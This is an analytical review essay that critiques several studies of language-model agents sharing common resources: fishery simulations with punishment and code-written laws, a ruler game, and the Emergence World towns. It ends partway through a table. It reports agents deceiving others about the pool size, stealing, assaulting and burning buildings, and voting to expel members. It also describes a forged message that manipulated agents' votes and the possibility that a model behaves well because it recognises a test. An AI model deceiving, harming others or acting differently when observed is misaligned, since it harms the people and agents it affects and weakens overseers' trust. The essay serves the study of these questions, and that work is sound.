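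Before using language models, Gupta and colleagues tested the design with ten simple programs that followed fixed formulas. When the researchers switched punishment off after fifteen rounds, cooperation faded, as it does in experiments with people. This result helps validate the simulation, but it is not evidence about language models.

The formulas also give the strength of the deterrent. Each program picks one neighbour at random, inspects it with some probability, and punishes any violation with some probability. If both probabilities are one half, an offender in a group of ten has about a 22% chance of being punished each round. By Becker's formula, the penalty must then be about four and a half times the value of the extra catch to deter a self-interested agent. The inspectors may stop punishing, because each gives up some of its own payoff to punish while everyone benefits from the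 fish saved.

Gupta and colleagues then tested groups of language models in rich and poor lakes, with altruistic or selfish starting strategies. They report that punishment and learning from successful neighbours could produce cooperation with different models, but that some models consistently sustained it better than others.

Punishment can make unwilling agents follow a norm, but it cannot correct a miscalculation of how much fishing the lake can sustain. If most agents overestimate this amount, they may vote for a catch limit that is too high and then deplete the fish while staying within the limit.

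### A ruler with a right to the rest

All these experiments give every agent the same right to fish. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent more power than the others, adapting an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people in 2011. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each may take up to $30 a round, in steps of $3. If less than $12 is left after the agents take their shares, the pool collapses. Otherwise, the remainder doubles, up to a maximum of $120.

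Unlike in GovSim, agents also earn something from what they leave behind. An agent receives one dollar for every three it takes, plus a quarter of whatever remains in the pool that round. Borah compared four versions of the game:

- **Equal agents** all choose at the same time.
- **A boss** chooses last, after seeing what the other three took, but has the same $30 limit.
- **A king** also chooses last and may take everything that is left.
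- **A king who can misreport** also tells the others how much the pool contains, and may lie.

Borah tested eleven models. For six of them, the table shows the percentage of five runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
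| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five runs per cell, small differences mean little. o3's drop from 40% to 20% when the king could lie amounts to one run. Average survival across the six models fell much further, from 90% with equal agents to 47% with a boss and 23% with a king. Across all eleven models, the pool also collapsed sooner where the boss or king took a larger share of what the others had left.

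Many of these kings harmed themselves as well as their subjects. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes it all earns $25 and ends the game. A king who takes only $15 earns $5 from that and another $15 as a quarter of the remaining $60. The pool then refills, so he can earn $20 every round and $240 over the whole game. Even a selfish king who planned ahead would therefore leave enough for the pool to refill. GPT-4o-mini's kings nevertheless took an average of 96% of what was available, and the pool collapsed after one round.

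Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5, which kept the pool alive in every run with equal agents or a boss but in no run with a king. Its kings and bosses both took an average of about 37% of what was left, so the difference in survival must come from when the kings took their share or how the peasants behaved.

The boss differs from the king in title and in having a $30 limit, a quota that the software enforces by blocking. GPT-5 runs always survived with the limit and never without it. The limit does not guarantee survival, since a boss can still take twice a sustainable share, and four of the six models often or always failed under a boss. But like any other block, the limit does not depend on an agent's skill or goodwill.

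A ruler with foresight holds back only while more rounds remain. In surviving runs that Borah charts for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds, then a large share of the pool in the last one.

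## GovSim-SelfGovern: laws written as code and put to a vote

In GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm lets the agents write their own limits, whereas the experimenter chose the $30 limit on Borah's bosses. Five agents share GovSim's lake, draft laws as short Python programs and vote on them. The software then runs every law that passes. In Hota and Jokinen's game, winning proposals never took effect.

### From draft to law

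Each round, the agents catch fish and discuss the state of the lake. Any of them may then propose a law, amend or repeal an existing one, or pass. A law can read facts such as the stock and each agent's last catch. It can change only a short list of settings, including each agent's catch limit, its savings, the common treasury and whether it remains in the game. A law limiting everyone to ten tons could look like this:

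```python
def limit_catch(world):
    for agent in world.agents:
        agent.catch_cap = 10
    return world
```

By default, the software takes back everything an agent catches above its limit, so breaking the limit gains nothing.

Before the vote, the software tests the law in a sandbox, a copy of the fishery where mistakes do no damage. It rejects a law that crashes, creates fish from nothing, overdraws the treasury or removes the last agent. It also rejects a catch limit that would leave any agent with less than the seven tons it needs each round, counting its savings. Agents without savings therefore cannot agree to all live on less during a shortage. The law's author sees what went wrong and may revise the law up to twice.

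Voters see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of what it changed in the sandbox, for example that Kate is "REMOVED from the game", but not the code. If a majority approves, the software runs the law at once and again at the start of every later round, until the agents amend or repeal it. One model plays all five agents in a run and writes the summaries.

The sandbox tests a law only against the fishery's state that day. In one run, Mistral Small 4's agents enacted a welfare law that topped up poor agents' savings without deducting the fish from the treasury. No agent was poor at the time, so the test did not reveal the error. Whenever a payment was later due under the law, the software cancelled it.

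### Three lakes

Five agents needing seven tons each require 35 tons a round. Since the remaining fish double, a lake can yield half its capacity every round without shrinking. Rehm compared three settings:

- **Plenty:** the capacity stays at 100 tons and yields 50, which is 15 more than the agents need.
- **Duress:** the capacity falls from 100 to 65 tons and then yields 32.5, leaving the agents 2.5 tons short each round. All five can still last the twelve rounds if they save enough of the early surplus.
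- **Fatal scarcity:** the capacity falls to 56 tons and then yields 28, enough for exactly four agents.

Eight models played each version five times, giving 40 runs and 200 agents per row of the table. A run counts as a success if it lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves. Expelled agents do not count as starved, so the last column gives the number of agents still fishing at the end.

| Setting | Arrangement | Successful runs | Agents still fishing, of 200 |
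|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | No laws | 52.5% | 125 |
| Plenty | Majority vote | 75.0% | 159 |
| Duress | No laws | 5.0% | 21 |
| Duress | Majority vote | 5.0% | 25 |
| Fatal scarcity | No laws | 0% | 18 |
| Fatal scarcity | Majority vote | 2.5% | 18 |
| Fatal scarcity | Majority vote, extended reasoning | 27.5% | 33 |
| Fatal scarcity | Dictator | 15.0% | 19 |
| Fatal scarcity | Majority vote, stocked treasury | 27.5% | 56 |

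When resources were plentiful, laws appear to have helped, but the evidence is weak. If laws made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). Correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made raises this to 21.1%.

The effect of laws also varied by model. Without laws, Claude Haiku 4.5's agents overfished in every round and never lasted the twelve rounds. With laws, they succeeded in four runs out of five, as one would expect if they needed a limit to correct their arithmetic. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, dropping from three successes to one. Mistral Large 3 never succeeded with or without laws. Its agents never overfished in the runs without laws, so those that starved must have caught too little from a lake that had plenty, a problem that a catch limit cannot fix.

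### Reasoning, a dictator and a treasury

Under fatal scarcity, one of 40 majority-vote runs succeeded, and the group in that run had voted out four of its five members. Rehm then tried three changes to find out why the other groups had failed.

When the models used extended reasoning, working through a problem at length before answering, groups enacted an average of 10.6 laws per run, up from 3.7. The number of expulsions proposed rose only slightly, from 147 to 156, but the number passed rose from five to 47. Much of that increase came from GPT-5.4 Nano, which had proposed no expulsions without reasoning but proposed 39 with it and passed 29. Reasoning did not help every model. Qwen 3.5 Flash's fisheries lasted 2.8 rounds on average, down from 10.4.

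Under a dictator, one agent decides on every proposal, and the software blocks any law that would remove that agent. All 32 proposed expulsions took effect. Dictators enacted slightly fewer laws than voting groups did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abolishing the vote. All six successes came from two models, Qwen 3.5 122B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number of agents still fishing rose only from 18 to 19, which suggests dictators mostly replaced starvation with expulsion.

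The treasury started with 100 tons of fish. Five agents living on a yield of 28 tons are seven tons short each round, so the treasury could cover the shortage for about fourteen rounds. Expulsion proposals fell to 49, of which five passed. With Qwen 3.5 Flash, all five agents kept fishing in every run. Five of the eight models still never succeeded. The agents had to pass a law to distribute the reserve, and GPT-5.4 Nano's agents proposed no laws.

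### Who voted against expulsion

Across the three settings, agents voting by majority without extended reasoning made 2,171 valid proposals. They passed 35.4% of the proposed catch limits but only six of the 366 proposed expulsions whose preview named a victim (1.6%).

Self-protection explains part of this. Under fatal scarcity, agents voted for only 6% of the expulsions that would remove them. Nearly all expulsion laws set a general criterion instead of naming anyone in the code, so an agent could learn from the sandbox preview that its own law would expel it. In groups without extended reasoning, agents under fatal scarcity supported their own proposals 66% of the time when the preview named others and 19% of the time when it named the proposer.

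But agents whom a proposal would have spared supported it only 18% of the time, so fear of being removed does not explain most of the opposition. Many of these proposals were also bad laws. Of the 118 that named victims under fatal scarcity, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, although a full lake could support four.

The law behind the only success under majority vote had the same defect. It took effect when the stock fell below 28 tons, subtracted 14 tons as a reserve and divided the remainder by seven to find how many agents could stay. The remainder was always less than 14 tons, so the law could never keep more than one agent. The law was described as a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. It passed by three votes to two, and three of the four agents it removed had voted for it. According to ForkLog, an agent called Mira in Emergence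 World also cast the deciding vote for her own removal.

### Expulsion now or later

The sandbox tests a proposed law against the current state of the game. If the law would expel an agent only in a future crisis, the models vote without being told which agent that would be. To measure how much this matters, Rehm took one law from a run and had the eight models vote on edited versions of it outside the game. The law limited catches in an emergency and removed any agent whose last catch and savings totaled less than seven tons.

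In one version of the expulsion law, the emergency threshold was just above the current stock, so the law took effect in the sandbox and the ballot named the agent it removed. The models approved this version 8.3% of the time. In another, the threshold was ten tons, so the law did not expel anyone yet, and approval rose to 54.7%. Rehm also tested matching laws that protected the same agent instead of expelling it. The models approved these 60.1% of the time when the effect was immediate and 63.0% when it was deferred. Expulsion therefore lowered approval by 52 percentage points when it was immediate and by about eight when it was deferred.

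Most voters noticed the clause. Two thirds of those who saw a summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal when giving their reasons, and 80% did when Rehm showed the code instead. With the code, approval fell to 35.4% for the deferred expulsion and 4.2% for the immediate one.

Since the two versions differed in both timing and naming, a follow-up experiment varied them separately. It gives these approval rates:

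| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Expelled immediately | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Expelled in a future crisis | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Delay had a larger effect than anonymity. Naming an agent in a law mostly affected that agent's own vote. When a deferred law named the voter, approval fell from 53.8% to 15.3%, but when it named another agent, approval fell only from 56.1% to 50.6%.

Rehm concludes that the form of a choice determines these votes more than the agents' ethical beliefs do. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for this experiment, because changing the threshold also changes what the law does. A voter could reasonably prefer a law that expels a member only if the lake nearly empties to one that expels a member today. In the full simulations, agents enacted 66 expulsion laws whose preview listed nobody, and only 24 of them were followed by a member's removal.

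Still, the version the models preferred would have been of little use. A stock of ten tons can sustain a catch of five, less than one agent needs, so an expulsion at that point could not make the fishery sustainable even for a single survivor. The full simulations also suggest that late expulsions help less. All seven runs that first removed a member in the opening three rounds finished without starvation, compared with one of six that first did so in the second half. However, there were few runs, and the groups that expelled members early may already have been healthier.

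A higher threshold could make deferral useful. In one Sonnet 4.5 run with extended reasoning, the agents voted three to two for a law that would remove the surplus members if the stock fell below 60% of capacity. At a capacity of 56, the law's formula correctly keeps four agents. The law removed one agent the next round, and nobody starved during the rest of the run.

The agents were less informed in a vote on Qwen 3.5 122B's law. The preview listed all five as remaining in the game, and all five voted yes. Four of them were out of the game two rounds later, after the software had recalculated who could meet their needs.

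### How instructions move the vote

In a further experiment, Rehm kept the law fixed and changed the accompanying information. The law expelled one named agent, either the voter or a peer. Under fatal scarcity, the prompt set the lake's capacity at 56 tons from the start and gave the arithmetic. Over twelve rounds, the lake can provide at most 364 tons (eleven catches of 28 tons and a final one of 56). That is enough for four agents, who need 336 tons, but not for five, who need 420.

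With no further guidance, the models approved their own removal 4% of the time under plenty and 34% under fatal scarcity. When Rehm added a note at the top of the prompt calling cooperation a virtue, approval under fatal scarcity rose to 91%. When the note instead told the agent to put its own survival first, approval fell to 2.5%.

In the abstract, Rehm attributes the swing to "a single sentence of framing", but both notes are several sentences long. The cooperative one also endorses expulsions and promises that the group's survival will reward sacrifice. Rehm therefore treats its effect as an upper bound on what framing can do. The models may mostly have been following instructions.

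The cooperative note increased support for expelling a peer by only six percentage points. A warning that the expelled peer would not survive reduced support by ten points, and a note requiring a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning reduced it by 28. Rehm takes this as a sign that procedure deters agents more than harm does. But the proposed law plainly broke the rule stated in that last note, so a model that simply obeyed the rule would also vote no.

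Extended reasoning seems to have made the models pay more attention to both arithmetic and rules. Across seven models under fatal scarcity, it raised approval from 34 to 53 of 70 ballots without the note on due process, but lowered it from 30 to 18 with the note.

More than 90% of ballots under every note reported an ethical concern, so the voters could at least recognize a moral problem. The ballot asked them directly whether they saw one, which probably raised the figure. The experiment's 5,760 ballots are not all independent evidence, because in the runs without extended reasoning, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the same vote in all five repetitions of every prompt.

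False information could also change votes. Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve an expulsion when fish were plentiful and nobody needed to leave. The most effective was a forged official correction claiming that fish were fatally scarce, that the victim had agreed to go and that support awaited it outside. It raised approval from 3 to 37 of 40 ballots. The result comes from one model and a message selected for its effect on that model, but the sandbox offers no protection against such an attack because it checks the law, not what agents tell voters about it.

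Wording has had large effects in other experiments too. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to choose between two options as if they were human. Anyone who chose A would survive, while anyone who chose B would die if too few others chose it. When the prompt stated that A guaranteed survival, the models chose B in 4.3% of trials. When it stressed that everyone would survive if most people chose B, they chose B in 68.8%. Each choice had the same consequences under both prompts, but the second left the models to infer that A was always safe, and some may have failed to do so.

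Wording also affects how much agents take from a common pool. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave seven models a single choice of how many tokens to extract, with a number already filled in. For each of the six numbers tested, filling it in made the models more likely, on average, to choose it. The effect was weaker when the prompt invited them to select whatever number they preferred and stronger when it described the number as the system's suggestion. The catch limits in GovSim-SelfGovern may work partly by suggesting a suitable catch, as well as by removing the gain from a larger one.

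### Whether a failed vote is a failure

Rehm describes rejected expulsions as a bottleneck that dooms the commons, and losing one member is better than letting all five starve. But an expelled agent has usually done nothing wrong, and governance often exists to prevent a group from harming an innocent member to save itself. A group that rejects an expulsion may be upholding that member's right despite the danger to everyone, or may only be failing to agree, and the vote count is the same in both cases.

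What happens to the expelled agent also matters, and the rules of the main simulations specified only that it was out of the game. If expulsion means losing a fishing licence, refusing to expel one agent when that would save four others looks hard to defend. If it means death, the agents declined to kill one member for the sake of the rest, which many people would consider right even when the killing would save more lives.

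Rehm's measure of success does not settle this, because a run fails if agents starve but can succeed if they are voted out. Under fatal scarcity without laws, 14 of Qwen 3.5 Flash's 25 agents were still fishing at the end, but none of its five runs counted as a success because some agents in each had starved. The one successful run under majority vote ended with a single agent, after the other four had been voted out. Whether that is better than the result without laws depends on what happened to those four.

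Rehm's agents expelled fewer members than research on moral dilemmas might have predicted. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable it was to harm one person directly in order to help many. All six rated it more acceptable after discussing the dilemma in groups than when they judged alone, although GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. Those models were judging other people's situations and were not at risk themselves. Rehm's agents also discussed their problem before voting, but they chose among specific laws, many of which removed more members than necessary, often including the voter.

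The clearer failures of governance were those where a harmless remedy was available. Mistral Large 3's agents starved while the lake was full, and most groups with a stocked treasury did not distribute enough of it to the members who needed it.

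## Emergence World: laws that nothing enforced

The software in Rehm's fishery carried out every law that the agents passed, whereas the criminal law in Emergence World existed only as text. Theft, violence and arson were illegal, but agents had a working tool for each. In the project's online documentation, Akkil and colleagues ask whether agents can "create, follow, and enforce their own laws without external authority".

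### Five towns with the same ten residents

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days each. In four of them, a single model played all ten residents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town was mixed, with Gemini and Grok playing three residents each and Claude and GPT-5-mini playing two each.

The map, tools, starting credits, weather and news were the same everywhere, as were the residents' names and roles. Flora, for example, was a resource strategist meant to change how credits moved through the economy, and Kade was a risk researcher meant to take gambles that others avoided. The prompts differed only in the line that named the model the agent was running on.

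Each agent had four needs, scored from 0 to 100: knowledge, self-care, energy and influence. Agents could recharge their energy only at home. They could die only by running out of energy or by a vote of the town, so a punch could not kill anyone directly. The agents also kept long-term memories, diaries and a record of their relationships, so a grudge could last for days.

### How the prohibitions reached the agents

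According to Akkil and colleagues, every agent received explicit rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding through the constitution, remarks in the prompt and tool descriptions. They reproduce the text from all three channels, and the constitution prohibited none of the five acts. The table shows the other two channels.

| Act | In every agent's prompt | In the tool's description |
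|---|---|---|
| Violence | "Physical violence is criminal" | Punching is illegal and "may result in consequences" |
| Theft | Illegal, risky and "not recommended" | "A criminal act" that the victim will notice |
| Arson | Nothing | "An extreme criminal act" |
| Deception | Nothing | No dedicated tool |
| Hoarding | Nothing | No dedicated tool |

The prompt banned violence at the end of a passage about influence, one of the agents' needs. Agents could restore influence lawfully by getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts or posting on the town billboard. They could also "assert social dominance through physical interactions", and the first two examples were punching and intimidating. The next sentence called physical violence criminal, so the prompt presented a crime as one way to meet the need. Under the heading "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", the prompt also warned that agents who only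 talked or watched would lose energy and influence faster.

The arson tool's description was similarly ambivalent. It called arson an extreme crime but advised agents to use the tool "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". An agent with a reason for revenge could take this as permission.

Anchor, the mediator, could use physical confrontation, and other residents also had combative roles. Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, had instructions in the prompt to "take what you can" and to trade, expose or weaponise information. Flora could use resources to "destabilize rivals". Only Anchor's instructions came close to calling for an act that the prompt classed as criminal.

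The constitution's five articles covered how to amend it, the duty to take part in civic life, the idea that status depends on contribution, agents' freedom to change their identity, and the ways to earn credits. A clause in the third article came closest to criminal law. It made agents accountable for the "physical and systemic consequences" of their actions but named no act or penalty. The constitution condemned only passivity, describing failure to participate as a violation of civic duty and stagnation as a breach of the social contract.

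None of the reproduced text bans deception or hoarding. Two articles required evidence for claims of progress and applications for credits, but the only consequence of a false claim was that it went unrecognised or unrewarded. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the explicit prohibitions, but elsewhere they define it as a "soft violation", an act that is morally questionable but breaks no explicit rule. Deception and hoarding do appear in the instructions for the language model that classified the agents' actions, which the agents never saw.

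Press reports repeated the longer list. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, a Fortune article (Angelo, 2026), included deception among the prohibited acts, and *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (Desmarais) included both deception and hoarding. The difference affects what the experiment can show, because lying, unlike theft, may not have broken a stated rule and so may not be evidence that one failed.

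No institution enforced the warning that assault "may result in consequences", because complaints to the police had no effect. The only restraints on an agent were its model's own tendency to avoid assault and the reactions of other residents, who could hit back, shun an offender or propose a vote against it.

### Crimes and survivors

Akkil and colleagues define a crime as a successful punch, theft or act of arson. The table combines the survival figures from their paper with the crime totals from their post on the company's blog.

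| Town | Crimes | How long the population lasted | Alive at the end, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | Full run | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | Within 7 days | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | About 4 days | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Full run | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 (237 in the paper) | Full run | 3 |

Every town had the same prohibitions, but one had no crimes and another had 683. Stating the prohibitions was clearly not enough to stop Gemini's and Grok's agents from committing crimes. The experiment cannot show how much difference the prohibitions made, however, because no town went without them. Without them, Claude's agents might still have committed no crimes, and Gemini's might have committed even more.

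GPT-5-mini's low total can't be credited to the law either, because its agents did little of anything. They cast no votes, and only 21% of the town's lawful tools had three or more users, compared with 73% in the Claude town. They died because they did not take the actions needed to keep their energy up.

Towns with more crime did not always have more deaths, since every resident died in a town with two crimes while nobody died in the town with the most. Crime may still have contributed to the deaths in the Grok town. A thief took credits that the victim needed to recharge, and a fire kept everyone out of a building for four hours, which could prevent a resident from recharging at home. But Akkil and colleagues do not trace the ten deaths to particular thefts or fires, and some of Grok's agents may have neglected their energy, as GPT-5-mini's did.

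Grok's reputation is also worse than these figures justify. Its agents committed about 46 crimes a day while they were alive, about the same rate as Gemini's, and violations made up a slightly smaller share of all actions in the Grok town (4.6%) than in the Gemini town (5.3%). Gemini's total is much higher mainly because its agents survived to the end. Hyland-Wood and colleagues nevertheless considered the original Grok town the most violent, and chose it for their rebuilt town for that reason.

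Trouble in the Grok town started within hours. Blackbox punched Anchor, who punched back in the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora back. By the end of the first day, five agents had committed violations, and chains of punches, threats and thefts continued until the town died out. Since the police did nothing, hitting back was the quickest way to punish an offender, but it was also an offence. Some of the 183 crimes may have been attempts at punishment.

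### Two totals for the mixed town

The blog post reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the per-agent violation counts in the paper by Akkil and colleagues add up to 237.

| Model | Agent | All violations | Arsons | Thefts | Violence | Violations as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Flora | 114 | 28 | 9 | 77 | 7.8% |
| Gemini | Mira | 102 | 25 | 11 | 66 | 3.1% |
| Gemini | Anchor | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6% |
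| Grok | Blackbox | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1.4% |
| Grok | Anvil | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Grok | Genome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Spark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude | Kade | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.07% |
| Claude | Lovely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Neither text explains the gap of 115. The two totals may come from different runs, since the company ran each town several times, or they may use different definitions. The project's documentation counts intimidation as a crime, while the paper's definition does not. But the paper's breakdown seems to include at least some intimidation, because the one act of violence listed for Kade was a threat. None of the quoted prohibitions names intimidation, so it is also unclear whether a threat broke the law.

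The paper's arson figures are inconsistent. The breakdown attributes 28 of the town's 55 fires to Flora, but a later account of Flora's campaign attributes 56 to Flora alone, including 12 on the twelfth day. On the tenth day, Kade accused Flora of burning 27 buildings. If that count was right, Flora had set at least 39 fires by the end of the twelfth day, so 28 is too low.

These discrepancies make the totals approximate, but Flora and Mira committed most of the crimes either way. They account for 216 of the 237 violations in the breakdown, or 91%. If Flora set 56 fires, their share would be 92%.

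The blog post also suggests that mixing models may "partially mitigate runaway escalation", because crime in the mixed town levelled off. The paper gives restraint among the residents as one possible reason. But the blog post reports that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents had died. With three residents left, the town had fewer offenders and fewer victims, so the plateau is poor evidence of restraint.

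### Whether peers corrupt a safe agent

Akkil and colleagues use the mixed town to argue that safety is a property of a whole population, not just of a model. They use the term "normative drift" for the shift in an agent's behaviour towards the norms of the agents around it. In the blog post, they go further and write that Claude-based agents adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in mixed populations, and that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

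Only one Claude agent, Kade, did so. It committed three violations in 4,122 actions, all against Flora in one episode. Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora, listing the fires, and then stole from Flora twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, lived among the same neighbours but committed no violations in about 4,000 actions. It built a brick monument to the dead and published a statistical analysis of aggression in the town.

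In the all-Claude town, Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions, a shorter record than in the mixed town. This would not be surprising even if the other agents had no effect on Kade's behaviour. At the mixed town's rate, Kade would commit about 1.3 violations in that many actions, and if violations occurred independently, it would commit none about one time in four. All three violations in the mixed town came from one quarrel, so they were not independent, and this makes the comparison even weaker.

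The two towns also differed in more than their norms. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so that run could not show how Kade would react to arson. Retaliation explains the episode at least as well as learning does. An agent that had absorbed its neighbours' norms would probably have robbed other residents too, or kept offending afterwards, but Kade did neither. A third explanation is that the police ignored complaints, and Kade may have stolen from Flora as a substitute for an official remedy.

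An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a single arsonist to an otherwise peaceful town of Claude agents. If Kade retaliated there too, provocation would be enough to explain its behaviour, since there would be no violent majority to learn from. Akkil and colleagues designed the platform to allow interventions like this, including adding a rogue agent, but the five-town study did not use them.

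The stronger evidence that agents are affected by the other models in their town is that Grok's violation rate was lower in the mixed town than in the all-Grok town. Its three agents in the mixed town committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, or 0.4%. At the all-Grok town's rate of 4.6%, they would have committed about 105. Gemini's rate fell less, from 5.3% to 4.2%, and GPT-5-mini's hardly changed.

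Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority" around it, but they also describe the Claude agents in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". The breakdown supports the first description better, since eight of the ten residents committed 21 violations between them. But it is hard to see how the norms of one town could have made Grok's agents behave better and Claude's behave worse. What happened to individual agents explains both results more easily. In the Grok town, an agent that punched another was likely to be punched back, while Grok's agents in the mixed town may have met neighbours who did not fight back.

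Some of the fall may come from the roles Grok played. In the all-Grok town, it played all ten residents, including Anchor. In the mixed town, it played only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist, leaving the most combative roles to other models. This explanation is plausible because in one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' studies with Grok agents, a single resident committed at least 86% of the crimes, and they attribute its behaviour to its prompt.

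Roles cannot explain everything, however. Akkil and colleagues report that when Grok played Kade in the all-Grok town, 3.6% of Kade's actions were violations, even though the role called for wagers, not violence. In the mixed town, Gemini's Anchor committed only three violations, far fewer than Flora or Mira, although Anchor's role was the one that mentioned physical confrontation. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would show how much of Grok's improvement was not due to roles.

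### Whether the agents were only playing a part

A common-sense objection to the experiment is that the agents were playing characters in a story rather than breaking laws. Live Science asks in the headline of *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* whether they would do the same in the real world. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who work outside Emergence AI, describe language-model agents as acting "from a prompt and a profile, not from their own interests".

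The text that the agents received considerably supports this objection. The descriptions of the punching and theft tools called the victim "another character", and the arson tool's description referred to what "your character" might be driven to do. This is the vocabulary of a game, so a model could reasonably infer that the designers had included the arson tool because they expected somebody to use it. However, Akkil and colleagues explain that they included these tools to create moral dilemmas.

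The agents' language also followed their roles closely. In Anchor's role, complacency was "the enemy", and when Anchor punched Blackbox back, it shouted about punching "the complacency out". Flora's role was about taxes and penalties for inactive agents, and its first threat to Anchor mentioned stagnation and tax evaders. These agents seem to have been acting out their instructions.

According to Live Science, the makers say the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities and behaviours. This explanation does not fit the Grok town, where the first punches came within hours. It fits Kade's theft on the tenth day better, though the theft also had a more immediate cause.

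All the models received the same roles and tools, but only some of them turned to crime on a large scale. Claude's Anchor had the same role as Grok's but committed no violence in 15 days. The classifier that checked every action found no violence anywhere in the Claude town, not even a threat. So the prompt may explain why crime was an attractive way to play the role, but the model determined whether the agent committed crimes.

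This reply shows that the models differ, but not how they would behave outside a game. Agents in real jobs also receive roles, and an unauthorised transfer of money causes the same loss whether or not the model was playing a character. But few employers would give an agent a tool for arson and advice on when revenge might justify using it. A model that treats punching as a move in a game may still refuse to harm a real customer. The same doubt applies to Claude's clean record, since a model can behave well because it recognises a test.

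Running the towns again with neutral roles and tool descriptions would help to show whether the original wording led to the crimes. If Gemini and Grok still committed hundreds of crimes, the wording would no longer be a plausible explanation. The rebuilt town does not test this, because it reused the original prompts and profiles.

### How far one run can be trusted

The company ran each configuration several times but published figures from only one run of each, which it chose as representative. Akkil and colleagues report that the numbers varied between runs but the general pattern stayed the same. They do not give the number of runs or the range of results, so readers cannot tell how much Gemini's count of 683 crimes varied from run to run.

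Hyland-Wood and colleagues partially checked these results by rebuilding the town. They report that their baseline reproduced the original results, but they used only Grok. They also found large differences between runs with identical rules and concluded that studies of agent societies need several runs per condition. The difference between no crimes and hundreds is probably too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences, such as Gemini's fall from 5.3% to 4.2% when it was placed alongside other models, could easily be.

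Akkil and colleagues mostly chose cheap models, such as "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions, to limit the cost of running ten agents for two weeks. The version of Grok they used does not reason before it acts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not the smallest model in Anthropic's range, so the comparison may have favoured Claude. The researchers warn against using the results to rank models, though many headline writers did so.

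The company has since run a second version with seven towns. According to 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese news item based on Bloomberg's reporting, it lasted 16 days and exposed the agents to phishing attacks and false information. In one scenario, agents accepted other agents' false claim without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The item does not give crime counts or mention whether anything enforced the towns' laws, so it cannot be used to check the figures from the first version.

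Based on the first version, Akkil and colleagues call in a blog post for "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software that sits between an agent and its tools and carries a mathematical proof that it blocks certain actions. In the paper, they argue that a prohibition in a prompt may fail under pressure, so software should block the action instead. They support this with theoretical results, including a proof that a suitable prompt can draw out any behaviour that a model has some chance of producing.

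Emergence AI sells agent systems to businesses, so it has an interest in persuading customers that the choice of model alone will not keep them safe. The argument may still be right. The Gemini and Grok towns show that a written prohibition can fail, and one run without crime does not guarantee that Claude will always obey. But the study did not test a verified safety layer in any of the five towns, and the only change that eliminated crime was a different model.

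## Emergence World: what the agents did with votes and credits

The designers of Emergence World wrote its criminal law, but the agents could pass laws of their own. The agents also voted on who received credits, which they needed to stay alive.

### How a proposal became law

A proposal needed the support of 70% of all agents, not 70% of the votes cast, so an agent that did not vote made it harder to pass. In a town of ten, the proposer counted as one vote in favour, and the proposal needed six more. It failed as soon as four agents voted against it, because it could then no longer reach 70%.

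The rule became harder to satisfy as agents died. If dead agents no longer counted, any one of the mixed town's three survivors could veto a law, because two votes out of three (67%) were not enough to pass it.

The Town Hall Administrator, which carried out the town's decisions, first checked each proposal for clarity and duplication. The residents could not see it.

A passed proposal could change a town's constitution, tools or population, but most of the lasting changes were to constitutions. Across the five towns, agents added 59 constitutional articles but only two tools, which they used nine times in total. No town gained an agent, though the mixed town tried to add one called Lux. The proposal was marked "implemented", and Kade and Lovely published a letter welcoming Lux, but Akkil and colleagues found that no such agent appeared.

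### What the five towns passed

The table combines the company's figures with those in Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*.

| Town | Proposals | Share of votes in favour | Articles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 98% | 32 |
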